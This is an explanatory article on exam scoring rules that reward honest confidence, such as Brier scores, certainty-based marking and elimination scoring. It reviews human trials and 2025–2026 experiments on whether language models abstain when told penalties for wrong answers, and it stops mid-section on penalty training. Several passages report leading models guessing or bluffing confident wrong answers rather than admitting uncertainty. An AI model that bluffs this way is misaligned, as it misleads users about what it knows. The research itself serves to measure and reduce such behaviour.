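In 1965 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed asking test-takers to give a probability for each option. The examiner then has to mark those probabilities in a way that rewards honesty. Simply giving marks equal to the probability placed on the right answer rewards overstated confidence. Someone who is 60% sure of A and 40% sure of B gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 marks on average by reporting those figures, but 0.6 by claiming to be certain of A.

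A proper scoring rule gives test takers their best expected score when they report the probabilities they actually believe. A well-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The examiner finds the difference between each option's reported probability and the truth (1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one), squares these differences, and adds them up. Lower totals are better.

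The student who gives A and B 50% each gets 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, whichever is right. Bluffing by claiming to be certain of A would give 0 if A is right and 2 if B is right, for an average of 1. That is worse than the 0.75 for admitting complete ignorance by assigning 25% to every option.

To see why honesty is always best, suppose a student believes that an option has probability p of being right but reports r. On average, that option adds

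p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

to the total. The student can't change p(1 − p), which depends only on what they believe. The other part, (r − p)², is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. The same holds for every option, so the student gets the lowest expected total by reporting what they really think.

Multiplying the Brier score by 4/3 and subtracting the result from 1 turns it into marks on a four-option question. Someone who is certain and right then gets 1 mark, and someone who gives every option 25% gets zero. The student in the example gets 1/3, the same as under Arnold and Arnold's rule. The two rules always agree when a person divides their belief equally among some of the options and the right answer is one of them. But someone who is certain of a wrong answer loses 5/3 of a mark under the Brier score and only 1/3 under Arnold and Arnold's rule, which is too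 little to discourage people from overstating their confidence.

The proof assumes that people want the highest expected score. Loss-averse people may still report probabilities that are closer together than their real beliefs, to avoid the largest penalties. (AI researchers have also used proper scoring rules as rewards when training language models.)

### Stating a level of confidence

Certainty-based marking asks for less than a full set of probabilities. Students choose one answer and say whether their confidence in it is low, medium or high. The physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin introduced it at University College London (UCL) in 1994, as Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence-Based Marking*, describes. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the marks are:

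| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Average mark | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | p | below 67% |
| Medium | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 | above 80% |

The average for medium confidence is 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2. This is higher than the average for low confidence, p, when p is above 2/3. High confidence averages 9p − 6, which is higher than the average for medium when p is above 4/5.

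The student who is torn between A and B should pick one with low confidence, which earns an average of half a mark out of 3. Medium confidence would earn an average of zero, and high confidence would lose an average of 1.5 marks. A low-confidence answer can't lose marks, so nobody has a reason to leave a question blank.

Gardner-Medwin used this scheme mainly for true-false questions, where a person's preferred answer always seems at least 50% likely to be right. For questions with more options, UCL also tried smaller penalties of 1 and 4 marks, which move the switching points to 50% and 75%. But newcomers' choices on a practice website seemed to fit the original scheme better.

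Small changes to the marks can remove the incentive to report confidence honestly. Gardner-Medwin criticizes a similar scheme with penalties of 1, 2 and 3 marks. All three confidence levels then break even when a student has a 50% chance of being right, so students score best by always choosing high confidence above that point and leaving the question blank below it. Those who honestly report low or medium confidence score lower than those who are brash or have worked out this strategy.

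The table compares the formats on a scale where full marks are 1, for the student who has ruled out C and D.

| Rule | Honest response | Mark | Average mark for claiming to be certain of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula scoring | Pick A or B | 0.33 on average | 0.33 |
| Elimination, original | Cross out C and D | 0.67 for certain | 0.33 |
| Elimination, Arnold and Arnold | Cross out C and D | 0.33 for certain | 0.33 |
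| Brier score, rescaled | 50% on A, 50% on B | 0.33 for certain | −0.33 |
| Certainty-based marking | Pick A or B, low confidence | 0.17 on average | −0.50 |

### Trials of elimination scoring

Bond, Bodger and colleagues (2013), in *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias*, tested the original elimination rule on life-science students at Swansea University. In a voluntary practice test of 25 five-option questions, students answered each question twice, once by choosing a single answer under formula scoring and once by crossing out options. The analysis covers 136 first-year and 40 second-year students.

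Scores were higher with elimination, at 48.3% against 44.0% for first-years and 38.0% against 34.6% for second-years. The students answered the same questions at the same sitting, and the original rule gives more marks for partial knowledge, so the higher scores don't mean that they performed better. Working through each question in both formats may also have changed their answers.

Bond and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's scores under either rule, but the study was too small to show that there was none. First-year men scored 3.8 percentage points higher than women with single answers and 3.7 points higher with elimination. With this many students, a gap of up to about 5 points could have been due to chance. The near-identical gaps suggest that the format made little difference to how first-year women scored relative to men. The second-years included only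 14 women, too few to say much.

KU Leuven in Belgium tried Arnold and Arnold's version of elimination scoring in real exams. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of 683 medical students in two year groups, who took the same paediatrics and gynaecology courses because of a curriculum reform. One group had elimination scoring in paediatrics and formula scoring in gynaecology, and the other had the reverse. All questions had five options. Each course had two exam dates with different questions, which gave four comparisons.

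Averaged over the four comparisons, 84% of students left at least one question blank under formula scoring, compared with 56% under elimination. This is a drop of 28.3 percentage points, or about a third in relative terms, though the paper gives it as 28.3%. The share of questions left blank fell from about 8% to 3%.

Students used the new format to express doubt on 15% to 19% of questions, most often between two options. Only about a third of these doubtful answers replaced blanks. The rest replaced single answers, which fell by 11 percentage points. Vanderoost and colleagues see this as indirect evidence that students guessed less, but acknowledge that cautious students may have hedged on questions where they were fairly sure of the answer. Such hedging would lower their scores. With five options, a student who is 80% sure of one answer and 20% sure of another would get 0.75 marks on average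 by choosing the first, but only 0.375 by keeping both.

In gynaecology, women left more questions blank than men under formula scoring (about 8.5 out of 80, against 7 for men), but slightly fewer under elimination. In paediatrics, there was no clear gap under either rule. Elimination therefore seems to have removed the gap in gynaecology, though the two rules were used with different year groups. It had no detectable effect on the difference between men's and women's scores.

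Other evidence suggests that expressing doubt depends on more than general caution. *Assessing engineering students with multiple choice exams* reports on two exams for engineering students at KU Leuven. Women expressed doubt more often than men in electrical networks (13.4% of questions versus 10.0%) but less often in philosophy (17.6% versus 22.8%). Women's and men's overall scores did not differ significantly in either exam.

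Vanderoost and colleagues found no significant effect of the scoring rule on average scores and concluded that it did not inflate grades. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the effect in their statistical model varies with students' grade averages, and the main estimate is for a hypothetical student whose average is zero. That estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 marks, on exams where average scores ranged from about 12 to 15, so they could have missed a difference of a mark or more. But results from the engineering exams also support their conclusion, since average scores and pass rates did not change from previous years.

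The survey evidence on anxiety is also mixed. About 27% of the medical students answered a questionnaire after receiving their grades. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that their stress was high, they averaged 3.6 for formula scoring and 3.1 for elimination. But when Vanderoost and colleagues asked them directly whether formula scoring would be more stressful, their average answer was neutral. Their slight preference for elimination was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract says that students preferred it. Among the engineering students, however, 78% of the 134 respondents preferred elimination.

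Students' opinions of these formats can change with experience. Immediately after the Swansea test, students in both years preferred elimination. In a second survey, taken after they had received their results and sat their real exams, the first-years who replied preferred single answers. The second-years, who had used elimination in most of their exams, still strongly preferred it, though only 17 of them replied.

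None of these trials measured reliability. According to Vanderoost and colleagues, two earlier studies of the original elimination rule found little or no improvement in reliability, and two others found it more reliable than negative marking.

### Trials of certainty-based marking

The evidence on reliability is better for certainty-based marking. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) analysed 17 medical exams at UCL, each with 250 to 300 true-false questions and more than 300 students. Average reliability was 0.924 with certainty-based marking and 0.887 with number-right scoring of the same answers. Number-right exams would have needed about 55% more questions to be as reliable, according to the Spearman–Brown formula.

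As with formula scoring, some of this gain could come from consistent differences in boldness rather than knowledge. Gardner-Medwin checked for this by splitting each exam into odd- and even-numbered questions and testing how well scores on one half predicted the number of right answers on the other. Certainty-based scores predicted it slightly better than number-right scores, with correlations of 0.829 and 0.814.

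So at least part of the gain was real. But by the same formula, an improvement of that size is equivalent to adding only about 24% more questions, not 55%. The remaining gain may reflect differences in temperament or in how well students judge their own knowledge. Gardner-Medwin would say exams should measure how well students judge their knowledge, because a lucky guess isn't knowledge and a firm misconception is worse than admitted ignorance.

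The UCL results also include a correction for poor calibration. If a student got too many or too few answers right at some confidence level, the examiners re-marked those answers as if the student had chosen the best level. This raised scores by an average of 1.2%. Correcting for underconfidence raised scores by more than 2% on 18% of papers, and correcting for overconfidence did so on 3%. Without the correction, underconfident students would have lost marks, just as cautious students do under negative marking.

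UCL found no significant gender gap in how students used the confidence levels. The 190 women and 141 men had similar percentages of right answers at each level, both in practice and in exams. All the students were more cautious in exams, and most had practised with the system beforehand. Gardner-Medwin accepts that men and women could differ temporarily when they first encounter it.

Certainty-based marking doesn't always produce honest answers, even when honesty gives the best expected score. Wu, Vanerum and colleagues (2021) studied 334 first-year physiotherapy students on six exams in *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items*. The study took place at Hasselt University in Belgium, which uses the method for some of its exams, according to researchportal.be's *Psychometric analysis of certainty-based marking on multiple-choice items*. Wu and colleagues used item response theory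 to estimate each student's real chance of getting each question right, and prospect theory to infer attitudes to risk from the certainty levels students chose.

Students reported too little certainty when they were likely to be right, which Wu and colleagues attribute to risk aversion and loss aversion. They took risks and reported too much when they were unlikely to be right. Students may also have misjudged their chances, since people are often underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. In either case, a student's stated certainty depends on more than what they know.

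However, small errors in judging their chance of being right lower students' average scores only slightly. At an 85% chance, the two neighbouring certainty levels in the Hasselt scheme had average scores of 15.30 and 15.25. Choosing the wrong level lowers the average score much more when a student's real chance is far from the switching point.

The scoring method can change who passes. Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie (2025), in *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)*, used both methods to score the answers of 935 medical students in Tehran on ten exams with four-option questions. The average score was 13.1 out of 20 under number-right scoring and 12.3 under certainty-based marking. Of the 141 students who failed under number-right scoring, 34 passed under certainty-based marking, while 85 of the other 794 students went from passing to failing.

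Rashidi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of what the students knew, so the results don't establish that the 85 were lucky guessers or that the 34 deserved to pass. They also kept the pass mark at 10 under both methods, which made the exam harder to pass when scores fell. The results did not count towards students' progress, so students may have taken less care over their certainty levels than they would in a real exam.

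Students tend to like certainty-based marking more for revision than for grading. In Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj's (2022) *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, 78% of students in Ljubljana considered it fair and 94% useful. Most wanted it in revision exams straight away but would have needed more practice before using it in graded exams. In Tehran, 49% of students called it fair, and 67% thought even a highly confident wrong answer should carry no penalty. Without that penalty, students would have no reason to admit doubt.

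Gardner-Medwin originally wanted certainty-based marking to make students think harder about their answers, but it isn't clear that it helps them learn more. In *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues found that students appreciated their course more when practice tests used the method, but did no better in the final exam.

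### Why few examiners use these formats

Large entrance exams such as India's NEET, Turkey's YKS and Spain's MIR use none of these formats. *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College* (Gardner-Medwin and Curtin, 2006) reports that colleagues elsewhere were usually enthusiastic at conferences but slow to try the method themselves. Gardner-Medwin calls it a puzzle that teachers so rarely use a method students accept so readily.

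Time is probably part of the reason. Students in Leuven strongly agreed that elimination took longer. They had to fill in a circle for every option, which meant 400 circles on the gynaecology exam instead of 80. In Tehran, the examiners added 15 seconds to the usual 90 for each question, an increase of about 17%. An examiner could use that time to ask 17% more ordinary questions, which would offset much of the 24% gain at UCL. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of exam, but it suggests that the net benefit is modest. The benefit would probably be smaller on questions with four or five options, where lucky guesses add less noise than on true-false questions.

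The scores are also hard to interpret. *Using certainty-based marking*, from the widely used online learning platform Moodle, gives the example of a student who gets 80% of answers right but receives only 50% of the maximum marks. Examiners therefore have to set new pass marks or convert the scores to a familiar scale. Moodle has certainty-based marking built in, but administrators have to change a setting to stop it from showing most students' grades as 100%.

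Some students and teachers at KU Leuven objected to partial credit because it gave marks to future doctors who had failed to rule out a dangerous option. Arnold and Arnold's rule limits this problem, because an answer that leaves two or more options open always earns less than half a mark, whereas the original rule can give three-quarters of a mark on a five-option question.

The wording of the task can also affect the results. Vanderoost and colleagues cite an experiment by Bereby-Meyer and colleagues in which students took more risks when marking possible options than when crossing out impossible ones, though the two tasks should be equivalent. After the exam, some Leuven students asked to mark only the possible options.

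Gardner-Medwin and Curtin noticed that students using certainty-based marking tended to be overconfident on questions with several options. They suggest that a student who has correctly ruled out some of the options may feel just as confident about the final choice between the rest. The student torn between A and B could make this mistake, and would lose an average of 1.5 marks by choosing high confidence. Lack of practice could also explain the overconfidence, since these questions were less common at UCL and Imperial College.

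Reusing old questions also becomes a bigger problem, because students who recognize a question can safely choose high confidence and get the full 3 marks. Practice matters more than on an ordinary test. UCL's students had online exercises that showed them how often they were right at each confidence level. On a national exam, candidates without this practice could score lower than others who knew no more.

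## What language models do when told the scoring rule

Students need clear instructions and some practice before they respond sensibly to a new scoring rule. With a language model, an evaluator can add the rule to the prompt, the text the model receives, and change the rule from one question to the next. Several teams tried this in 2025 and 2026 and found that telling a model it may abstain often changes its behaviour a great deal, while telling it how many points it will lose for a wrong answer has much less effect, and sometimes none.

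### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it makes clear how the evaluator will score errors and abstentions. Most benchmark questions don't mention scoring. The researchers want evaluators to add open rubrics to existing benchmarks instead of building more hallucination tests, because those tests rarely appear on the leaderboards developers care about.

As in human exams, an evaluator can set a threshold either by penalizing errors or by rewarding abstention. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version. At a threshold of 75%, a right answer would earn 0.25 points, a wrong answer would lose 0.75 and an abstention would earn zero. Kalai and colleagues mostly used the version that rewards abstention, though a small trial with penalties gave similar results.

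Some evaluators already subtract points for errors. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. On the SimpleQA results described earlier, GPT-5-mini would have a net score of −5% and o4-mini −56%. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very hard expert questions, instead reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Calibration error doesn't penalize wrong answers as such, since a model that got every question wrong with a stated confidence of 0% would be perfectly calibrated. If the evaluator doesn't mention a penalty in the prompt, the model can't adjust to it.

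### Four leading models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on four leading models of late 2025, using all of SimpleQA's short factual questions. They wanted to see whether the scores would give a developer a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. Their example was a consistency check, in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether the answers agree. The system gives the first answer if they agree and abstains if they don't.

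The table shows average scores per question, with penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Check | No rule stated, penalty 0 | No rule stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
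| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

When the prompt didn't state a rule, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's share of wrong answers from 28% to 9% and GPT-5's from 44% to 14%. (This share is the difference between the first two columns of scores.) But it threw away some right answers, so accuracy fell for all four models, and a developer who went by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties Kalai and colleagues tried (0, 1, 3 and 9).

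The gain at zero penalty is partly a product of the design. The prompt there instructed models always to guess, so Kalai and colleagues changed the check to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. The extra point or two of accuracy comes from having two attempts. The open rubric adds a signal about which version of the check to use. At a penalty of 1, the check already raised scores when the prompt didn't mention the penalty, so subtracting points is enough to reward caution.

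Telling the models the scoring rule also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose, from 0 to 50%, 75% and 90%.

The four models still didn't abstain nearly enough. Without the check, they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them.

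For Gemini 3 Pro, the check worked better than the stated rule. Even without a rule in the prompt, its checked answers would have scored about 0.61 − 3 × 0.09 = 0.34 at a penalty of 3. But the check takes more computation, since it needs two answers and a judgement for each question.

Telling a model that wrong answers carry no penalty can also change its results. With no rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and was less accurate than o4-mini. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, overtaking o4-mini's 20.2%. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of its extra answers were right, so most of its earlier abstentions had avoided wrong answers.

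Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model could follow stated scoring rules perfectly and still bluff in ordinary conversation.

### Raising the penalty to 100 points

The four models on SimpleQA at least moved in the right direction as the threshold rose. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found almost no movement in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, which used a test called RiskEval. They told ten models that a right answer would earn 1 point, an abstention would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose a set number of points, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. On HLE, where the models got most questions wrong, they still answered almost everything.

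The models also stated their confidence in each answer, which barely changed with the penalty either. Wang and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored if it had abstained whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. They divided all scores by 1 plus the penalty, so that a wrong answer never lost a model more than one point. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09, and GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to almost zero. All ten models would have scored higher, but still lower than a program that always abstained.

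Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. On HLE, though, that information was poor. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 84 percentage points. An answer with a 91% chance of being right is worth giving at any penalty up to about 10. So the failure to abstain was partly overconfidence and only partly a failure to respond to the penalty.

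The prompt may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues asked for the model's best answer and stated the penalty, but left the model to work out the threshold. They also tried a version that told models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, and the results hardly changed.

### Permission to abstain

A prompt that states a scoring rule tells the model both that it may abstain and when it should. Moon (2026) separated these two instructions in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), taken from different stages of training. Moon gave them 500 short factual questions with Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule. Half of the prompts added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

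The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained. Moon also tested some larger models, two of which are included.

| Models | "I abstain" line | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | No | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Average of the 12 | Yes | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | No | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | Yes | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
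| OLMo 3.1 (32 billion) | No | 9 | 66 | 67 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 (32 billion) | Yes | 57 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although under the rule a higher threshold should raise abstention.

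Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that permitted abstention without giving a threshold produced a rate of 55%. Asking for a short reply reduced the rate to 9%, so the "I abstain" line probably didn't work just by restricting the format.

Moon reports that in *I-CALM* (2026), by Zong and colleagues, the reward for abstaining affected models' decisions far more than the penalty for errors did, and an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B answer far fewer questions. The finding about rewards seems to conflict with Moon's own results, because in Kalai and colleagues' wording the threshold is also the reward for abstaining, and raising it had almost no effect. Moon suggests that models may respond to whether abstaining earns a reward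 but not to the reward's size.

### What following a threshold requires

An evaluator who saw only the 91% might conclude that the models were obeying the rule. Moon argues that a model needs three things to follow a threshold and gain from it:

1. Abstaining has to be an available reply.
2. The model has to compare the threshold with a probability of being right.
3. The model needs a usable estimate of that probability, and has to act on it.

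The "I abstain" line supplies only the first.

A simple check for the second is to compare a model's responses to the same question under different thresholds. If a model abstains at 75%, it should also abstain at 90%, unless its estimate has changed. Without the extra line, the 12 models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the worst model did so on 40%. These reversals could partly be noise, or the stated threshold might have changed a model's estimates.

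On 50 questions, Moon also showed the models their own earlier answers, stated the chance that each was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the chance is 70%, for example, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. Moon measured how much decisions shifted with the threshold when they should have, and subtracted any shift when they shouldn't have. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 models averaged 0.04.

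They did better on an abstract version with no question or answer in the prompt, scoring 0.18. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the version with their own answers. But when they had to decide whether to answer, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about 3 points, even with the "I abstain" line.

Some models seem to meet the third requirement, acting on an internal estimate. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 four-option questions, first without the option to abstain and then with it. They compared each decision to abstain with the model's earlier confidence, controlling for the question's difficulty. According to Moon's summary, confidence predicted abstention and, in one model, was also a cause of it.

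When Kumaran and colleagues stated a confidence threshold for answering, large models abstained more as it rose, but not at the right rates. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, and a model following the threshold would never have abstained. Models can abstain too much at low thresholds and too little at high ones.

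### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model can estimate its chance of being right but doesn't apply the threshold, an ordinary program can apply it instead. Moon had each of the 12 models answer every question, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the model's tendency to say yes into a probability that the answer was correct. The program gave the answer only if this probability was above the threshold.

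| Threshold | Answered, with "I abstain" line | Right, of those answered | Answered, with outside program | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At a threshold of 50%, the program clearly scored higher, mainly because it answered far more questions. The models with the "I abstain" line missed many points by abstaining when they had a better than even chance of being right. At 75%, the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 90%, both methods scored about the same as always abstaining.

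The comparison favors the program because Moon worked out the probabilities from the same set of questions. But when Moon worked them out on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied them to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the program answered too often. At a 75% threshold, it scored lower than it would have by always abstaining, and lower than the "I abstain" line. An evaluator using this method needs questions with known answers that resemble those the model will be asked.

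The small models' flat abstention rates may also be more reasonable than they look. When the models had to answer every question, they got only 35% to 61% right. With the "I abstain" line, one version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 50%, and 32% of its answers to those questions would have been right. If it couldn't tell which ones it knew, abstaining on all of them was sensible.

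Moon also tested four of the small models on SimpleQA questions. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, they scored lower than they would have by always abstaining, as did the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested. But the small models, unlike the leading ones, didn't clearly abstain more at the higher threshold. Stronger models may follow stated thresholds better, but the RiskEval results suggest that recent models don't necessarily follow them well.

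### Moon's attempt to teach the rule

Moon then briefly fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 trivia questions. The training examples used thresholds of 50% and 90%, and taught the model to answer only when its estimated chance of being right was higher than the threshold. Moon tested it at those thresholds and at others not used in training.

A model that had learned the rule would answer most often at the lowest threshold. This one answered 17% of questions at the 30% threshold, 31% at 50%, 4% at 60% and 1% at 75%. Moon trained another version on four thresholds, and it came closer to the expected pattern, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It still failed a test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions at new thresholds didn't match the training rule closely enough.

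The model's learned behavior was also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the share of questions the first version answered at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to more than 90%. The second version also started answering almost every question. Someone who tested either version with only one prompt could have badly misjudged how it would behave in use.

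The trial leaves open the possibility that training can work. At the 90% threshold, only about 3% of the training questions called for an answer, so OLMo 3 may simply have learned to abstain whenever the threshold was high. The same training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. At a 75% threshold, which was not used in training, its score rose from −0.05 to 0.09, where always abstaining scores zero. That result comes from a single training run.

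### Questions with no right option

In multiple-choice tests, abstaining can also be the right response to a faulty question. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right option from each of 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions, so the models could only pick one of the nine wrong options or abstain. Kim and Jung told the models that a right answer would earn 4 points and a wrong one would lose 1, as in India's NEET, and that they should abstain if no option was valid.

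To distinguish this from ignorance, Kim and Jung looked at questions that a model had always answered correctly in their original form. On these questions, GPT-5 picked a wrong option 10% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19%. Claude Sonnet 5 is the newest model in any of these experiments, and none of them tested the strongest models of late 2026.

Kim and Jung also varied the penalty and the instructions for six of the models. The table shows how often three of them picked a wrong option on questions they had previously answered correctly every time:

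| Prompt | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that no option may be valid, penalty 0.5 | 13% | 47% | 10% |
| Told that no option may be valid, penalty 1 | 13% | 46% | 9% |
| Told that no option may be valid, penalty 2 | 13% | 46% | 10% |
| Told to abstain if uncertain, penalty 1 | 22% | 65% | 33% |
| Told only the scoring rule, penalty 1 | 24% | 76% | 31% |

Again, the results changed with the wording but not with the penalty. The penalty shouldn't matter much in this experiment, though, because a model that has worked out the answer and can't find it among the options should abstain whether a wrong answer loses half a point or two points. With 4 points for a right answer, the three penalties also set fairly low confidence thresholds for answering, at 11%, 20% and 33%. The results are therefore weak evidence that models ignore penalties. The effect of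 wording is more informative. Telling Gemini 3.0 Flash about the possible fault cut its wrong choices by more than two-thirds, so it could often detect the fault but didn't act on it when the prompt gave only the scoring rule.

Results may also be better in mathematics than in other subjects, because a model can calculate the answer before comparing it with the options. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 47% of 340 questions from a range of subjects, compared with 14% of mathematics questions. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways, including the number of options.

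### Examiners' other formats

*Check The Scoreboard* (Balepur et al., 2026) tested 31 models under six scoring schemes from education, and the prompts explained the scoring. Five of the schemes were formula scoring, two kinds of elimination scoring, certainty-based marking, and dividing belief among the options. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks, which ranged from school science to graduate-level subjects.

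The sixth was "answer until correct", in which a test-taker keeps trying until they find the right option. On a four-option question, a right answer earns 1 point on the first try, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and nothing on the last.

To see whether these schemes measured anything new, Balepur and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of the models with their ranking under number-right scoring. A correlation of 1 means the same order. These are the results for ARC, the school science benchmark:

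| Change to the test | Correlation with the number-right ranking |
|---|---|
| Numbers instead of letters for the options | 0.98 |
| Options in a different order | 0.96 |
| Certainty-based marking | 0.95 |
| Formula scoring | 0.94 |
| Reworded instructions, same scoring | 0.93 |
| Dividing belief among the options | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | 0.86 |
| Elimination scoring, both versions | 0.80 |

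Formula scoring changed the models' ranking about as much as rewording the instructions did. The theory predicts this when test-takers rarely leave blanks, and the strongest models rarely abstained. On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions on many subjects, GPT-5 got 93.8% right under number-right scoring. Under formula scoring it scored 0.920, close to the roughly 0.917 (0.938 − 0.062/3) it would have scored by answering every question with the same accuracy.

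Command-R+ abstained more than any other model, much like a cautious student. It got 75.1% of the MMLU questions right under number-right scoring, so its expected score under formula scoring would have been about 0.668 if it had answered everything, but it scored 0.618. It probably abstained on many questions where it would have done better than chance, though the different prompt may also have changed some of its answers. Balepur and colleagues had told the models to abstain if they were "not confident", which is close to the advice that Davis criticized in 1967 for losing test-takers marks.

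The larger changes under the other schemes don't all reflect differences in ability. Llama 3.1 70B got 88.5% of the ARC questions right under number-right scoring, but scored zero when it had to divide its belief among the options and 0.14 under the simpler version of elimination scoring. Since it knew most of the answers, it most likely scored zero because it failed to reply in the required format. ARC was also easy for most of the models, and many had nearly the same accuracy, so small changes in score could move them several places in the ranking.

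Answer until correct seems the most likely of the schemes to measure something useful, because its rankings generally came closest to those on LLM Arena, a site where users vote for the models whose replies they prefer. Balepur and colleagues suggest that this is because users like models that respond well to correction. On ARC, for a smaller group of models, its correlation with the LLM Arena ranking was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for number-right scoring. However, it can take much more computation, because the model has to process the question again on each try. On the hardest benchmark, the typical model processed almost 30 times as much input text as under number-right scoring.

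## What happens when models are trained with penalties for wrong answers

Stating a penalty in the prompt often changes a model's behaviour very little. A developer can instead apply the penalty thousands of times during training, so that the model adapts to it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that this can teach models to abstain, mostly on questions they would probably have got wrong. However, some models also stopped answering questions they could have answered correctly.

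### Why training without a penalty reinforces guessing

In reinforcement learning on graded answers, a model answers each training question several times, and a program gives each answer a number called a reward. Training then adjusts the model to make behaviour with higher rewards more likely. Developers usually give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is number-right scoring.

Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time. Without a penalty, answering earns 0.3 on average and abstaining earns 0, so training reinforces guessing. With a penalty of 1, answering earns

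0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

and training reinforces abstaining.

Learning to abstain is right if the model will never get more than 30% of its answers correct. But with practice it might have reached 80%, where answering earns 0.6 points on average. Once it always abstains, it produces no right answers for training to reinforce, so it keeps abstaining. The risk is greatest early in training, when the model is weak. The theory of test scoring doesn't have this problem because it assumes a student's knowledge stays fixed during the exam.

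### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained separate copies of small models with different penalties for wrong answers. Replying "I don't know" earned zero. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics and a 1.7-billion-parameter model on medical multiple-choice questions.

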